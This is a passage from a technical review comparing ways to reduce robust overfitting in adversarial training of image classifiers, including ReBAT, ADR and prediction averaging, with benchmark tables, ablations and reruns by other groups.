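Here f̄ is the averaged network, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The EMA uses τ = 0.999, so it averages over roughly the last 2.6 epochs. Averaging and the penalty both start at epoch 105, five epochs after the first learning-rate drop. ReBAT also makes that drop much smaller.

These are the main CIFAR-10 results, under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 or a close variant:

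| Method | Plain PGD, best and last | With the method, best and last | Weights tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 48.81%, 43.19% | 50.38%, 47.18% | Raw |
| Averaged predictions | 47.74%, 41.84% | 50.59%, 49.62% | Raw |
| Self-guided label refinement | 47.7%, 40.2% | 51.2%, 50.2% | Raw |
| ReBAT | 47.51%, 42.31% | 51.13%, 51.22% | Averaged |

The peaks are within a point of each other, and the plain baselines differ by more than that, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. However, the decline from the peak is largest with ADR and absent with ReBAT. Dong, Xu and colleagues chose their best checkpoints by test-set accuracy, which slightly inflates both of their best figures.

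### Rebalancing training after the learning-rate drop

Wang and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to an imbalance in the game between the training algorithm and the attack. While the learning rate is high, the network cannot fit every attacked image, and robust accuracy stays roughly constant. When the rate drops, the network can fit small details, including patterns the attack has added.

Suppose an attack adds faint dog-like patterns to a training photograph of a cat, so that the network classifies it as a dog. After the drop, the network memorises this image as a cat, so it starts to treat those dog-like patterns as evidence for a cat. An attacker can then make the network classify a test photograph of a dog as a cat by adding more of the same patterns.

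This account predicts that training mistakes in one direction should become test mistakes in the other. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of classes before and after the drop. For pairs where the network often mistook attacked training images of class A for class B, the rate at which it mistook test images of B for A later rose more. The correlation grew after the drop and stayed near zero in a run without one. Lee and colleagues saw matching timing in their runs, where robust test accuracy began to fall just as the network started to fit the 10,000 hardest training images.

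Wang and colleagues also found no overfitting when they kept the learning rate at 0.1 for 1,000 epochs. When they lowered the rate, sharper drops led to more overfitting. But Stutz and colleagues saw some decline at a constant rate of 0.05, so a constant rate may not prevent overfitting in every setting.

ReBAT follows from this diagnosis. On CIFAR-10 it divides the learning rate by 1.5 instead of 10, which keeps the network from fitting fine details so easily. Separate runs with the averaged network show how much each change contributes:

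| Learning rate divided by | Penalty towards the average | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 49.89% | 43.83% |
| 10 | Strong (λ = 10, then 60) | 50.56% | 48.98% |
| 1.5 | None | 50.81% | 50.58% |
| 1.5 | Mild (λ = 1) | 51.13% | 51.22% |

The smaller drop alone gains 0.9 points at the best checkpoint and nearly 7 at the end. Adding the teacher gains another 0.3 and 0.6 points, but makes no difference with a divisor of 1.3. Most of ReBAT's advantage over ordinary averaging therefore comes from the schedule, and anyone who already keeps an EMA can try the smaller drop without writing a new loss.

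The smaller drop reduced clean accuracy at the best checkpoint from 83.5% to 81.9%. A variant called ReBAT++ also strengthens the training attack to 10/255 after the drop. It gains only another 0.4 points of robust accuracy and loses 3.2 points of clean accuracy.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, tested what the average adds in a different way. They trained one student to match an EMA teacher's predictions on clean images, with a squared penalty, and another to match its own current clean predictions. The gap between robust training and test accuracy was almost the same for both, and much smaller than in plain PGD training. The averaged network was clearly more robust just after the learning rate dropped, but the student without the EMA teacher nearly caught up by the end. Most of the reduction in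 overfitting therefore came from training the network to make consistent predictions on clean and attacked images, whether or not the teacher was an average.

### The feedback risk

A teacher built from the student can pass the student's mistakes back to it. The teacher has learned too little early in training and may have overfitted late in training. Lee and Chung found that an overfitted checkpoint makes a worse teacher than an earlier one from the same run.

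Zhang and colleagues measured the risk of starting early by varying when their penalty began. Starting at epoch 1 gave 79.5% clean accuracy and 49.6% under AutoAttack, while starting at epoch 100 gave 83.6% and 50.8%. The early start reduced the gap between training and test robustness, so the lower accuracy came from slower learning rather than overfitting.

Li and colleagues varied the share of the label that comes from the network's own predictions. At a temperature of 1, a share of 0.2 gave 83.5% clean and 54.9% robust accuracy, and a share of 0.8 gave 69.1% and 48.3%. The noise is considerable. Temperature has no effect on the labels at a share of 0, yet three runs at different temperatures had robust accuracies between 43.7% and 45.8%. The drop in accuracy from a share of 0.2 to 0.8 is still far too large to be noise.

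A share of 0.8 worked well for Dong, Liu and Shang, whose teacher was already trained, while ADR ends at 0.95 with a teacher that is still being trained. ADR's lower starting share and its correction for the teacher's mistakes probably allow the higher final share, and a run without the correction would test that.

The other methods limit the effect of bad predictions mainly by keeping the hard label. With averaged predictions and ReBAT, the hard-label loss always has its full weight, so it keeps correcting the student. Dong, Xu and colleagues also raise the penalty gradually, and a bad prediction from one epoch makes up only a tenth of the new average. ReBAT starts distilling only once the network is fairly accurate. In self-guided label refinement, keeping the predictions' share of the training label below 0.5 guarantees that the true class has the highest probability.

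Keeping the hard label creates a slower problem, which a simple calculation shows. Suppose the student matches its target exactly, and the average then catches up with the student. At T = 1, the next target is

λ · (old target) + (1 − λ) · y

Each round multiplies the target's distance from the hard label by λ, so at λ = 0.95 the distance halves after about 14 rounds. A moving teacher's labels therefore harden as the student learns them, while a fixed teacher's labels stay soft. Penalizing the student for differing from the average has a similar effect, because the penalty vanishes once the two agree and only the hard-label loss remains.

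This may be why several of these methods delay overfitting without ending it, although real networks do not match their targets exactly. With the usual tenfold drops in the learning rate, Wang and colleagues' averaged network still lost 1.6 points by the end despite its strong penalty. When they used averaged predictions on a WRN-34-10, robust accuracy fell from 52.9% to 50.6%.

A temperature above 1 stops the hardening because it softens the target every round. With ten classes, T = 2 and λ = 0.95, the same calculation settles at about 18% for the true class and 9% for each of the others. ADR's final settings on CIFAR-10 therefore tend to make the targets underconfident. They would also erase the differences between the wrong classes if the network did not keep relearning those differences from other images. On CIFAR-100 the temperature falls to 1, so by the end of training it no longer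 prevents the hardening.

Wang and colleagues offer a reason why softer targets help, as do Wu, Wang and Chen. But *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that the field still has no unified view of how softer targets raise the peak and reduce the later decline.

### Reruns by other groups

Averaged predictions have the best independent support. Dong, Xu and colleagues reported a 2.9-point gain under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues measured a gain of 3.3 points in their own experiments, and Wang and colleagues measured 2.6.

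Wang and colleagues' runs also include ordinary weight averaging, which gives a stricter comparison:

| Data and network | Weight averaging, best and last | Averaged predictions, best and last |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 variant | 49.89%, 43.83% | 50.12%, 49.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 52.65%, 46.34% | 52.88%, 50.56% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 variant | 25.83%, 20.51% | 25.84%, 24.99% |
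| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 variant | 19.47%, 15.56% | 18.02%, 16.13% |

With early stopping, averaged predictions do no better than averaged weights, and they do worse on Tiny-ImageNet. But at the end of training, they do much better on the CIFAR datasets. The two methods could also be combined, since the raw weights can still be averaged.

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports 50.72% for ReBAT at the best checkpoint and 50.70% at the last, confirming that ReBAT avoids the decline. Both figures are about half a point below the original ones and apparently come from a new run. The stronger training attack again helped little, adding 0.2 points at the best checkpoint while clean accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.6%.

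There is less evidence for ADR. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists it at 26.42% in a CIFAR-100 comparison, but this is Wu, Wang and Chen's own figure for ADR with TRADES, so it is not a replication.

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) also uses moving averages of predictions as soft labels, in fast training against attacks that change only a few pixels. It proves that soft labels lower a bound on how steeply the adversarial loss can change, and combines soft labels with a TRADES-style loss to make catastrophic overfitting less likely.
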